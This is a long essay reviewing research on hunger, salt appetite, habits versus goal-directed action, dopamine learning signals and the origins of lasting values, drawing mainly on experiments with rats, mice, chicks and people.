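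The best evidence that relief matters comes from a longer experiment, in which Betley and colleagues trained mice to press a lever for food and compared two groups of eleven. One group was hungry, while the other was well fed but had its AgRP neurons stimulated. At first both groups pressed at similar rates, but over fifteen sessions the stimulated mice pressed less and less, until they pressed little more than they did without stimulation. The stimulation continued however much they ate, so eating never brought relief. They still ate as much as before when food was free, which suggests that they had not stopped liking the food. Relief may be more important for keeping up the effort to get food than for eating food that is freely available.

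The experiments by Chen and colleagues seem to show the reverse. The researchers also used flavoured gels without calories, but they stimulated the neurons *before* the mice ate and switched the light off when the gel arrived. After four days, eight mice preferred a flavour they had previously liked less. The two flavour experiments differ in several details, but timing is the obvious explanation for the opposite results. Chen and colleagues gave the flavour just after AgRP activity had stopped, whereas the other experiment gave it during the activity. Food normally arrives as the activity is ending, so Chen and colleagues' procedure is closer to a natural meal.

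Chen and colleagues also gave six fed mice a lever that switched on their own AgRP neurons for five seconds at a time. With food available, the mice pressed it repeatedly, in bouts followed by eating, much as people take a long walk before a big dinner to work up an appetite. The mice kept pressing in later tests without food. But another six mice, which had learned about the lever with no food around, hardly pressed it. So the activity becomes rewarding only after a mouse has learned that it goes with eating.

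This result is difficult for the view that hunger motivates animals only by making them want to reduce it, because the mice worked to produce hunger when they had none. However, it does not show that hunger is pleasant. Chen and colleagues suggest that their rivals measured the valence of AgRP activity while it lasts, whereas their own experiments measured what remains after it stops. They accept that an unpleasant signal could help drive the search for food.

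In the preprint *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026) offer a mechanism by which both groups could be right. They used a drug to activate AgRP neurons in mice and measured dopamine in the nucleus accumbens, a brain area important for motivation. Activating the neurons alone did not raise the average level of dopamine, but when chow appeared, it produced a much larger burst of dopamine than usual. The effect was specific to food, as the response to a plastic tube did not increase and the response to cocaine fell. Silencing AgRP neurons in hungry mice greatly weakened their dopamine response to food.

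The researchers traced the effect to reduced inhibition of the cells that release dopamine. After AgRP activation, these cells received inhibitory signals about half as often as in control mice. AgRP neurons do not connect directly to the dopamine cells and seem to influence them through another part of the hypothalamus, using NPY.

Dopamine also affected how much the mice ate. Suppressing dopamine neurons for the first five minutes after food arrived reduced eating over the next half hour, but suppressing them from the tenth to the fifteenth minute did not. In another test, the experimenters suppressed the neurons only when a mouse approached food. The mice approached as often as before but ate less. This is slightly odd, because if dopamine makes food attractive, one would expect fewer approaches too. Perhaps AgRP neurons make mice approach food through some other pathway, and dopamine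 matters more for starting and continuing to eat.

On this account, hunger is unpleasant in itself and also makes eating more rewarding. This is plausible and fits the earlier experiments better than either claim alone. But Bacharach and colleagues measured dopamine, not how unpleasant the mice found AgRP activity or how much they enjoyed their food. If Berridge is right about dopamine, their results show that hunger makes mice "want" food more, but not whether it makes them "like" food more.

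Food cues may also reduce appetite. *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety* (2025) describes a pathway through which the smell of food can begin to produce fullness before a meal. The sight or smell of food therefore has several effects at once on a hungry animal, beyond prompting it to eat.

### Wanting salt that had only ever tasted bad

Laboratory mice have been hungry and eaten many times, so it is hard to tell how much of food's attraction comes from past meals. Salt allows a cleaner test because laboratory food contains plenty of sodium. Researchers can therefore make a rat need salt for what is almost certainly the first time in its life, as Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*.

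*Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013) describes an experiment with twelve rats. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who co-wrote the dopamine review.) A metal lever came out of the wall with a distinctive sound, and a tube then delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A different lever and sound predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats did not have to do anything to receive either solution. They soon learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever, but they turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

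After at least fifty pairings of each kind, the researchers injected the rats overnight with a diuretic and a hormone, which together mimic a severe lack of sodium. The next day they presented the levers again without delivering any solution. The rats had still only ever found strong salt disgusting. Yet the first time the salt lever appeared, they went to it within seconds, and sniffed, grasped and gnawed it. They pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any previous day. Before the lever came out, one rat went to the place where it would appear.

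The rats almost completely ignored the lever that predicted nothing, so the injections had not simply made them keen on levers. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change, though it was already high. Robinson and Berridge concede that experience with the sugar lever might have made it easier for the rats to find a second lever attractive.

Over 80% of the rats also licked their paws or stuck out their tongues towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, as if they were already enjoying the taste. The researchers delivered the salt again only after these tests. The rats then showed about forty times as many pleasure reactions to it as on any earlier day, and fewer than half as many disgust reactions. Enjoying the salt did not make the lever any more attractive than it had already become.

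The rats used what they had learned about the lever, that it goes with saltiness, but they had never learned that saltiness could be good. Hull's theory can't easily explain why they approached the lever, because salt had never reduced any of their drives. Theories that set a cue's value by its past results can't easily explain it either, since every past result was unpleasant. These theories predict that the rats would keep away until they had tasted the salt again, and would then change their behaviour gradually. Instead, the need for salt seems to have combined with the memory of its taste to give the lever a new value immediately.

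Robinson and Berridge express this with the model from Zhang and colleagues. Leaving aside a term for later rewards, a cue's attractiveness is its learned value plus log κ, where κ represents the animal's current state. If the state is the same as during training, κ is 1 and log κ is zero, so the salt lever stays repulsive. If κ is large enough, the sum becomes positive. Adding log κ could therefore turn a bad cue into a good one, which multiplying its old value by a positive number could not do. The formula doesn't explain why only the salt lever changed. Robinson and Berridge accept that, for this to happen, the rat must remember what the lever predicts, not just how bad it was.

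The rats' behaviour looks much more like attraction to the lever than a plan to get salt. They gnawed the lever, as rats do with cues for food and sugar. Gnawing would make little sense as part of a plan, because the salty liquid arrived by itself.

After about five days with free access to salt, the rats had largely lost their attraction to the lever, and it partly repelled them again. This suggests that the attraction depended on their need for salt. It is weaker evidence than the first approach, though, because the rats had drunk a milder salt solution in their cages as they recovered and could have learned from that.

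The experiment used only twelve rats, but the change was so large and fast that chance is an unlikely explanation. Earlier research had found that sodium-deficient rats drink more of an almond or banana flavour that they previously had with salt. Salt may be a special case, because wild animals often run short of it and evolution has probably equipped them to seek it out. Elephants in Kenya reportedly follow the smell of volcanic smoke back to caves where they once chewed salty rock. Robinson and Berridge suggest that drugs could similarly make cues more attractive to people with addictions than their past experience would justify. The rat experiment suggests this is possible, but it isn't evidence about addiction.

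It is also unclear how much dopamine contributed. In a separate set of 21 rats, split among four conditions, Robinson and Berridge measured a protein that neurons make after being active. Sodium deficiency and the salt lever together greatly increased this protein in the nucleus accumbens and in the region that contains dopamine neurons. But activity in a region doesn't show which chemical matters there. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the accumbens had no effect on salt appetite, although the same drug reduced the eating that AgRP neurons caused in Bacharach and colleagues' mice. Attraction to a cue for salt could still depend on dopamine even if salt appetite does not.

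A need can make an animal pursue something it has only ever experienced as bad. This seems to hold more for cues than for chosen actions, because rats that have to act to get salt have often failed to do so until they had tasted it while salt-deficient.

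## How can experimenters tell a plan from a habit or a reflex?

A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it. It may also press out of habit, having done so many times in the same box, or because the lever itself has become attractive, as the salt lever did to rats that needed salt. The pressing looks the same in each case, so experimenters change something about the food or the lever and see whether the pressing changes too.

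In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if there is evidence that the action depends on both. The belief is that the action causes a certain outcome, and the desire is for that outcome. If a rat's lever pressing depends on the belief, the rat should press less once pressing makes no difference to whether food arrives. If it depends on the desire, the rat should press less once it no longer wants the food. An action that passes both tests is goal-directed. Researchers can also use the tests just to define goal-directed action, as *Hierarchical Action Control* does, so that they can study rats without first deciding whether rats have beliefs.

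The tests also bear on an old dispute about learning. Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, while Edward Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that Tolman's theory implies a rat will press a lever less if it is full, or if pressing no longer produces food. On Thorndike's theory, food strengthens the response when the rat receives it, so a later change in the food's value shouldn't affect pressing until the rat presses again and gets a different result.

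*The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test for the belief that an action produces an outcome, called contingency degradation. After a rat has learned to press for food, the experimenter starts giving it the same food whether or not it presses, and the rat presses less. It might also press less because the free food fills it up or keeps it busy at the food tray, so the test is more convincing if the rat has a second action that earns a different food. Then only the action whose food has become free should decline.

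### Spoiling the food

Experimenters test for the desire with outcome devaluation. Most later devaluation experiments follow the one in Adams and Dickinson's *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), which Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson summarise in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (2005). Hungry rats first learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets. The experimenters then gave one group pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. After several such pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets. A control group received pellets and injections at separate times. Finally, all the rats could press the lever again, but pressing it now produced nothing. The rats that had learned to dislike the pellets pressed less than the controls.

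The experimenters withheld the pellets during the test so that the rats could not learn from it that pressing now brought something disgusting. If they had learned this, Thorndike's theory could have explained why they slowed down. But no rat had ever pressed the lever and received a pellet it disliked, so the rats must have combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that pellets are disgusting.

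After much more training, however, rats keep pressing for a food even when they have learned to avoid it or have just eaten their fill of it. Their pressing is then a habit, a response that the situation triggers because the animal learned it there, whatever the outcome is now worth.

Showing that an action is a habit is harder than showing that it is goal-directed. A rat that keeps pressing a lever may have a habit, but it may also have forgotten which food the lever produces, or the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest drop in pressing. *Hierarchical Action Control* notes that habits are more complicated than they look and not straightforward to identify.

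Practice doesn't always produce habits. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan review experiments in which rats could press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another. Even after extensive training, devaluing one of the foods made these rats work less for it. Rats with only one lever and one food also seem to remain sensitive to devaluation at the last step, when they put their heads into the food tray. The evidence for this is weaker, since in one of the main experiments the effect was significant only when the researchers pooled healthy rats with rats that had brain damage.

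Damage to particular brain areas provides better evidence that habits and goal-directed actions have different causes. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, learn to press fairly normally, but they still press less for devalued food, however long they train. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, near the front of the brain, keep pressing for devalued food even after only moderate training. If habits were only a faster or more fluent form of goal-directed action, it would be strange for each kind of damage to remove one and spare the other.

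### A stored value and a looked-up value

A small calculation shows how an animal could learn from reward and still ignore a change in what the reward is worth. Suppose a pellet is worth 1, and the animal stores a single number, V, for the value of pressing. V starts at 0. After each press it moves a fifth of the way towards the reward that the animal received:

new V = old V + 0.2 × (reward − old V)

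The 0.2 is the learning rate, and the part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward the animal received and the reward it expected. V is 0.2 after one rewarded press, 0.36 after two, and about 0.89 after ten.

Next, the experimenter makes the pellets repellent while the animal is away from the lever. The animal doesn't press during this stage, so V is still 0.89 when the test begins. During the test, pressing produces no pellets, so V falls to about 0.71 after one press and 0.10 after ten. V would fall just as quickly if the pellets were still delicious, so experimenters compare animals whose pellets were made repellent with controls, and don't treat a decline during the test by itself as evidence of a plan.

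A planner stores different information. It knows that pressing produces a pellet, and separately what a pellet is worth. To evaluate pressing, it multiplies the probability of a pellet by the pellet's worth. Before the illness that gives 1 × 1 = 1. If the pellet is now worth 0, it gives 1 × 0 = 0 at once, without a single new press. (A repellent pellet should really have a negative value, but 0 is enough to stop the animal from pressing.)

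Learning of the first type is called model-free because the animal needs no model of which outcomes follow from which actions. It stores only a number for each action, which Daw and colleagues call a cached value. The planner is model-based, and in longer tasks it has to search through a branching tree of actions and their consequences, as a chess player does. Daw and colleagues propose that habits come from model-free learning and goal-directed actions from model-based planning.

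Their more original proposal is about why a brain would have both a planner and a model-free learner. Model-free learning makes poor use of experience. A laboratory rat usually has to press the lever and then go to the food tray, and a model-free learner bases the value of pressing on the value it has already stored for going to the tray. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 for both actions, and the learner updates each one in the order it performs them. After one pellet, going to the tray is worth 0.2, but pressing is still worth 0. After ten pellets, going to the tray is worth 0.89 and pressing is worth 0.62. A planner can use each new fact immediately, at every step. But planning takes time and memory, and each extra step of the search can introduce another error.

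On this theory, both systems estimate an action's value, and the brain uses the estimate it judges less uncertain. Early in training, that is the planner's estimate, because the planner makes better use of a few trials. With practice, the stored values become more accurate, and because retrieving them requires no search, they eventually control the lever press. The planner still controls going to the tray, which requires a shorter search. It also keeps control when there are two actions and two foods, because the rat has less experience with each. Simulations of the two systems reproduced all these patterns.

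The researchers built the theory with the rat experiments in mind and aimed to match the general pattern of results rather than the exact numbers. The switch to habit depends on two assumptions: that searching adds some error at each step, and that the world may change, so old experience gradually becomes less relevant and neither system becomes completely certain. Both are plausible, but matching these experiments does not test them independently.

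### Why a hungry rat may not press harder

The calculation always gave the planner the correct value of a pellet, but experiments by Bernard Balleine suggest that rats often don't know what a pellet is worth, even when they are hungry.

*Animal emotion* describes a 1992 experiment in which Balleine trained well-fed rats to press a lever for a food they had never eaten before, either high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. He then made some of the rats hungry and tested them without delivering any food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others, but rats that had already tried the food while hungry did change how much they pressed. A rat apparently had to learn how good the food was when it was hungry before it would work harder for it. Balleine and Dickinson call this incentive learning.

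The same thing happens when animals become less hungry. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* (1995), Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues trained hungry rats to press a lever for pellets and then made them less hungry. This had no detectable effect on their pressing unless they had previously eaten the pellets when not deprived of food. *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* describes a similar result with thirst. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and pull a chain, one for food pellets and the other for liquid sucrose. When the experimenters made them thirsty, the rats worked harder for the sucrose only if they had previously drunk it while thirsty. *Orbital frontal cortex updates state-induced value change for decision-making* (2018) reports incentive learning in mice too.

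Illness can work in the same way. Balleine and Dickinson made thirsty rats ill once, just after the rats had pressed a lever for sucrose. In a later test, the rats pressed less only if they had tasted sucrose again in the meantime and discovered that it now disgusted them. The rats in the 1981 experiment would have had the chance to make the same discovery about their pellets, because they ate them several times while the aversion was developing.

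So the value that a planner looks up also seems to be a stored one, which the animal updates by eating or drinking. The rat can be flexible about how to get food while relying on an out-of-date record of how good the food is. I therefore need to correct my calculation, because the planner's estimate drops to 0 only when the animal finds out that the pellet is worth 0.

These results limit the claim that hunger drives planning directly. Hunger alone did not make a particular food more valuable to Balleine's rats. It affected their plans through what they had learned by eating while hungry. The woman may also have learned to value a sandwich more when hungry, but people have eaten while hungry since infancy, so they would rarely notice having learned this. The results fit Patrick Butlin's view that hunger is not itself a desire. A hungry animal finds food more rewarding, but it would want a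 particular food more only after eating that food while hungry.

Hunger does immediately affect actions that are very close to the food. In Balleine's experiments, rats had to push open a panel to reach the food tray, and their panel-pushing changed with their hunger straight away, even though their lever-pressing didn't. Balleine and colleagues tested whether an action's position also matters when the food has become repellent rather than less needed. They taught sixteen thirsty rats to perform two actions in order. Half learned to pull a chain and then press a lever, and the other half learned the reverse. In a single session, the sequence produced sucrose. Eight rats received lithium chloride immediately afterwards, and the other eight received it six hours later, too late to associate the illness with the sucrose. The next day, with no sucrose available, the rats that had received lithium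 chloride immediately performed the second action less often than the other rats did, but the first action just as often.

In a second experiment, all the rats became ill straight after the sucrose session, and then half of them tasted sucrose again. Those rats performed the first action less than the others did, but tasting sucrose again made no difference to the second action. Balleine and colleagues conclude that a Pavlovian process affects actions close to the food, and that more distant actions depend on what the animal has learned about the food's value by consuming it.

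This distinction may explain some conflicting results. Robert Rescorla found that rats performed an action less often after its food had been paired with illness just once, even though they hadn't tasted the food again. But his rats could reach the food tray without pushing a panel, so their lever was in effect closer to the food. When Balleine removed the panel from his own apparatus, lever-pressing became directly sensitive to hunger. I find this explanation persuasive, though I'm a little uncomfortable that the relation between hunger and planning would depend on such a small detail of the apparatus. It would help to know whether "close" means distance, time or the number of actions left to perform.

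### Running after food that runs away

A Pavlovian response is an innate reaction, such as approach or withdrawal, to a cue that predicts something good or bad. According to *Motivational control of goal-directed action* (Dickinson and Balleine, 1994), the effect of such a cue depends on whether the predicted outcome is relevant to the animal's current state, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. The rats that needed salt are an example. Hunger therefore seems to affect Pavlovian responses more directly than it affects plans.

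To separate these responses from goal-directed actions, experimenters can set up the task so that approaching the food keeps the animal from getting it. This works better than devaluation, which is a poor test because rats also approach a food tray less when its food has lost its value.

Hershberger (1986), in *An approach through the looking-glass*, did this with forty hungry chicks, four days old when training began. He put each chick in a narrow alley with a familiar food cup, which a device moved in the same direction as the chick. For twenty control chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick, so they had to walk further than usual to reach it. For the other twenty, it moved twice as far, so running towards the cup only increased the distance to it, and a chick had to walk away from the cup to reach it.

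Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the food on each trial. For half of each group, only the cup moved. For the other half, everything the chick could see moved with it. When only the cup moved, the control chicks reached the food on 99% of trials, and the chicks that had to walk away reached it on 35%. When everything moved, the figures were 94% and 22%. Many of the chicks that had to walk away chased the cup down the alley repeatedly. Half of the chicks in the worst group never learned to reach the food reliably, even from about 8 centimetres away. When Hershberger switched the device off at the end, they walked to the food without difficulty.

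These chicks had plenty of evidence that approaching the cup drove it away, so they probably didn't approach because they believed it would get them food. But Hershberger did not conclude that approach is Pavlovian. He thought the chicks intended to see the cup get closer, and that their muscles automatically worked to reduce the difference between what they intended to see and what they saw. Because the apparatus reversed the effect of moving, each correction made the difference larger. On this account, the chick has a goal but can't choose the movements that would achieve it. People steering a boat with a tiller for the first time have a similar problem, although most get used to it.

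One detail favours the Pavlovian interpretation. When only the cup moved, a piece of glittery tape on the wall marked the place where the chick would meet it. The chicks in this group first learned to go to the tape, where they turned and ate, but they later got worse, turning towards the cup too early and chasing it away. The sight of the cup apparently drew them away from a method they had already learned for getting the food. However, the chicks sometimes snatched a beakful of food as the cup moved off, and this occasional success could have encouraged them to keep chasing.

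Habit can't fully explain why chicks approach signs of food, however. In another experiment, researchers force-fed chicks from hatching, so the chicks had never walked up to food or pecked at it and had no habit of getting food that way. They still approached and pecked at a light that signalled food.

### Looking for habits in people

Much of the research on people uses a different method, the two-step task, which Nathaniel Daw and other researchers introduced in 2011. In one version, a player chooses between a blue and a green spaceship. The blue ship usually flies to the red planet and the green ship to the purple planet, but about three times in ten, the chosen ship flies to the other planet instead. On the planet, the player asks an alien for treasure. The chance of success changes slowly over the game.

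Suppose the player takes the blue ship, lands unexpectedly on the purple planet and gets treasure. A model-free learner would choose the blue ship again because it led to a reward. A model-based planner would switch to the green ship because that ship usually goes to the purple planet. People typically behave like a mixture of the two. As Kool (2018) explains, planning lets people change how they pursue a goal without relearning everything, but it takes more time and effort than retrieving a stored value.

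The two-step task measures something slightly different from habit. The model-free player responds to a reward she has just received, whereas an overtrained rat keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants. The task also doesn't normally involve the long practice that produces habits in rats.

Researchers have tried to repeat the rat experiments with people. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a success with 31 volunteers, who learned to press keys for two snacks. Some trained for one day and others for three. Each volunteer then ate one of the snacks until it lost its appeal. In a test afterward, the three-day group was less sensitive to this change than the one-day group.

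de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce habits through extra training, and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students learned to avoid a mild electric shock by pressing a foot pedal. A white rectangle on the left of the screen meant that a shock to the left wrist was coming unless they pressed the left pedal, and the same was true on the right. One group saw each signal twice and the other saw it 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected one of the electrodes, told the students that they had done so, and showed the signals again. A student with a habit should have gone on pressing the pedal for the disconnected wrist, but the group with more training was no more likely to do this.

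A second experiment used a loud noise instead of a shock, and a third used rewards. The last two repeated the snack experiment. These samples were larger than Tricomi's, with at least 24 people in each group, so the repeated failure is unlikely to be due to chance. It is perhaps less surprising than it seems, because thirty-three pedal presses are very few compared with the number of times most people have locked their front door. The students had also just heard that the shock was gone, and they had little else to think about during the experiment.

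In devaluation tests, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding for devalued outcomes, and researchers had suggested that they form habits too easily. But weak planning could produce the same result. If practice doesn't change how people perform on these tests, the tests may not be measuring habits. De Wit and colleagues think weak planning is the better explanation.

Later experiments have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) describes a game that people played on their phones during everyday life. Those who trained for longer were less sensitive to devaluation, as in rats. The most engaged players were more likely to remain goal-directed, even though they had more practice and earned more rewards. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) reports inflexible responses after a single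 session of about an hour. However, the researchers had to exclude about half of the participants in one experiment and 30% in another. Nobody has yet checked whether the task predicts people's habits outside the laboratory.

Habits that researchers create may well be weaker than everyday ones. *Demonstrating and disrupting well-learned habits* (2020) discusses a study in which people spent five days practising a response to a target. They could override the response with a simple plan of the form "if X happens, I will do Y", but such plans did not stop people from smoking.

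The phone experiment also found that people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed, not more habitual, and that model-based learning was related to neither. The analysis was exploratory, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, habits are not simply the stored values that Daw and colleagues proposed.

### A dopamine signal that teaches repetition

A habit could develop because an animal keeps doing the same thing in the same situation, without keeping track of how much reward it received. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, found a dopamine signal in mice that seems to support this type of learning.

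The signal is an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal does and how strongly its brain predicted that action from the situation. Suppose a mouse hears a low tone, and its brain predicts with a probability of 0.5 that it will go left. It goes left, so the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction rises to 0.6. If the mouse goes left again, the error is 0.4 and the prediction rises to 0.68. The calculation resembles the earlier one for pressing a lever, but it doesn't include reward. The prediction would keep rising even if going left now led to something worthless.

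In the experiment, thirsty mice poked their noses into a central hole and heard a burst of tones. They got a reward for going to one side when the tones were mostly low and to the other when they were mostly high. Dopamine in the ventral striatum responded strongly to reward. In the tail of the striatum, at the back, dopamine hardly responded to reward or to the sound, but it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded hemisphere.

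This signal behaved as one would expect of an action prediction error, rather than a signal of movement alone. It shrank as the mice learned the task, even after the researchers accounted for changes in how fast and how sharply the mice turned. It was also smaller when a mouse had just made the same choice after the same sound. It grew again when the researchers replaced one of the familiar sounds with white noise, although the movement was familiar. Rewards that were larger or smaller than expected did not significantly change it.

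The researchers then used light to release dopamine in the tail of the striatum as the mice made a choice. Over the session, the mice became more likely to make that choice after similar sounds. The light did not make them more likely to make it on the same trial, so the dopamine seems to have affected learning rather than movement. Releasing dopamine later, when the mice found out whether they had won a reward, had no such effect. The mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received the stimulation, which suggests they found it neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Mice that had lost the dopamine cells supplying this region learned more slowly than other mice and never became as accurate.

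A system that only repeats past actions can't learn a task by itself. In Greenstreet and colleagues' computer model, such a system kept choosing left and right at random because it had started that way. When the researchers added a second system that learned from reward, the reward system learned the right choices and the repetition system made them more consistent. The two together learned faster than the reward system alone. The repetition system gradually took over when the researchers also assumed that the reward system's control of action fades once it has little left to learn. The mice showed a similar pattern. Switching off cells in the tail of the striatum had no significant effect early in training, but it consistently affected the mice's choices once they were right more than about 65% of the time.

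This is good evidence that some dopamine cells teach actions without encoding value. It is weaker evidence about habits, because the theory predicts insensitivity to devaluation but the main experiments did not test it. Other laboratories have found that dopamine in the same region also responds to threats such as a puff of air. Greenstreet and colleagues saw this in their own mice, and suggest that separate groups of cells might carry the two signals.

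Dopamine's role in learning is probably broader still. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025, *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*) recorded dopamine in rats learning which neutral cues go together, before any cue had been paired with reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting the neutral cues as well as errors in predicting reward. Defenders of Timothy Schroeder's learning-based theory of desire will now have to say which dopamine signals matter for desire.

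Greenstreet and colleagues think that habits of this type are still related to value. A mouse starts repeating an action because the action has been getting it a reward. Once the action becomes a habit, the mouse keeps doing it despite short-term changes in what the reward is worth. So an animal's habits can be evidence of what it wanted while it was learning them, even if it no longer wants it.

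## How do needs and pleasures give rise to lasting values?

A newborn wants milk, warmth and relief from discomfort. Thirty years later, the same person may refuse to tell a lie that would help her and spend her weekends making chairs she could buy for less. Neither honesty nor carpentry meets a bodily need, but she may care about both for decades.

She could have acquired these values by finding out what feels good, coming to care about things that led to what she already wanted, setting herself goals, or learning from the people around her. These processes probably work together, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

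### Learning from pleasure and pain

A rat may have to eat a food while hungry before it will work harder for that food. What an animal learns this way can outlast the need. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield cite an experiment in which starlings preferred food they had previously received while deprived, even though they were no longer hungry. Similarly, a lonely child who enjoys helping in her grandfather's workshop might still like workshops after she makes friends.

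This suggests that feelings help to create values, but some researchers think that feelings merely reflect them. Shenhav reviews theories of both kinds. On one view, feelings reflect values that the brain has already calculated, so regret reflects that another option would have been better, and happiness reflects how often things have recently turned out better than expected. On another view, people learn values from their feelings. When a person enjoys a meal at a restaurant, her enjoyment becomes a stored value that guides her next choice. Feelings could also influence a decision as she makes it, as when she imagines how a risk might turn out, or they could belong to a separate system that competes with her considered judgement, as a craving seems to.

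Unlike all these theories, Shenhav's own hypothesis does not include an estimate of value separate from feelings. On this hypothesis, every situation a person experiences, remembers or imagines has some feeling attached, and she acts to reach the situations that would feel better. Someone writing a grant application may think about winning the grant, missing the deadline, an unread email and lunch. Each thought brings a feeling, which is stronger if the outcome seems vivid or likely, and these feelings together determine whether she keeps writing. She does not need a further process to rank finishing above eating.

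On this hypothesis, a lasting value could be a stable tendency to feel good or bad about certain prospects. The carpenter keeps working on a joint because a loose one would bother her. But the hypothesis is hard to test, because Shenhav counts mild and almost neutral feelings as well as strong ones. He cites studies to support the prediction that people's choices follow their feelings about outcomes more closely than the objective size of the rewards. This could also happen if people chose using an estimate of value that they didn't feel, since £10 is worth more to some people than to others. A better test would be to look for people who value an option highly without expecting it, or its consequences, to feel good.

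### Caring about the means

Something that predicts a pleasure can become valuable too. de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, a talk on how learning theory applies to people, gives the example of a mouse that hears a sound and then receives cheese. The standard model works like the earlier calculation for lever pressing, except that it also counts the value of what comes next:

change = reward + value of what comes next − current value

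Suppose the cheese gives a reward of 1, nothing of value follows it, and the sound's value starts at 0. For simplicity, suppose too that each value changes in one trial rather than gradually. The sound's value then rises by 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. If a light now starts coming on before the sound, it brings no cheese directly, but it leads to the sound, which is worth 1. The light's value therefore rises by 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. Value spreads backwards in this way from food to whatever leads to food, and a banknote can acquire value by the same process.

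Juechems and Summerfield mention early experiments in which a cue for both food and water became more valuable than a cue for only one of them. This may be part of why people care so much about money and approval, which lead to many different things.

However, this type of value should fade when the cue stops leading to a reward, as the stored value of pressing a lever does once the pellets stop. The carpenter may have started because her grandfather praised her, but she still makes chairs years after his death. De Font-Reaulx objects more generally that if people valued everything beyond the innate rewards only because it led to those rewards, science and love would matter to them only as ways to get food or sex or to avoid injury.

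A defender could answer that carpentry has become rewarding in itself. Musicians, for example, enjoy the patterns in a piece while playing it, as Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) note in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*. Praise would then explain why the carpenter began, and the pleasure of the work would explain why she continued. This is plausible, but it leaves open why fitting two pieces of wood together is a pleasure.

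It is also hard for an observer to tell whether someone values a thing for its own sake. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, observe that reward functions meant to represent people's goals often mix their ends with their beliefs about how to achieve them. A woman may give honesty the same high rating whether she cares about it for its own sake or thinks that liars usually get caught.

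### Goals that create their own rewards

A program that learns to play a video game can use the score as its reward. Animals in nature have no such score, a problem Juechems and Summerfield call the reward paradox. An animal receives tastes, sounds and warmth, and has to work out what they are worth. Evolution has presumably made food rewarding to hungry animals, but that does not explain why a hamburger is worth less to a committed vegetarian.

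Their answer revives part of Hull's drive theory. An animal has a desired level, or setpoint, for each of several needs, and an action is rewarding to the extent that it brings the animal closer to its setpoints. Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. Its straight-line distance from its setpoints is √(3² + 4²) = 5. A unit of water would reduce the distance to √(3² + 3²), or about 4.24, a reward of 0.76. A unit of food would reduce it to √(2² + 4²), or about 4.47, a reward of 0.53, so the animal should drink. After two units of water, another would bring a reward of only 0.44, while a unit of food would bring 0.78, so the animal should switch to eating.

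Juechems and Summerfield propose that people learn additional setpoints for things such as financial security, moral worth and professional status. A student who has decided to become a lawyer finds good exam marks rewarding because they bring her closer to that goal. She does not have to imagine every possible career and calculate which would bring the most reward. Once the carpenter has decided to make a chair, a joint that holds is rewarding even if nobody else sees it.

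Some human behaviour fits this account. Taxi drivers tend to go home once they have earned a certain amount, even on busy days when they could earn more. In an experiment by Juechems and colleagues, participants built virtual zoos by choosing between offers of lions and elephants. Their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of, so a zoo with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Participants gave about equal weight to the number of animals on offer and to which animal they were short of. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain, tracked how much a choice corrected the imbalance, not how many animals the zoo contained.

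The experiment suggests that the brain can calculate value from the distance to a goal. It is weak evidence that people's own goals work this way, because participants earned money for keeping the numbers balanced. Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge as another limitation that both animals were ultimately worth money. They also accept that people do some things simply because they like them, such as having more dessert when already full.

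The account explains why exam marks matter to someone who wants to be a lawyer, but not why she wants to be one. She can't have chosen that goal for its reward, because on this account the reward depends on the goal. Juechems and Summerfield propose that simple needs lead to goals, which then require more complex goals, and that friends and advertisers suggest others. They say they don't know how people choose goals, but suspect that the process is partly arbitrary and partly tied to a person's sense of who they are. De Font-Reaulx sees a regress here, because acquiring a goal looks like a kind of learning, and learning requires a standard of success, which goals were supposed to provide.

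### How a goal changes what a person notices

Most models of learning start with a description of the possible situations and then add how good each one is. Amir and colleagues propose that both the description and the evaluation come from the agent's goal. Suppose a man can walk to the park by any of six routes. If he only wants to reach the park, he can treat all six as equivalent. If he also wants coffee, it matters which routes pass his favourite café, and he has to distinguish them from the others.

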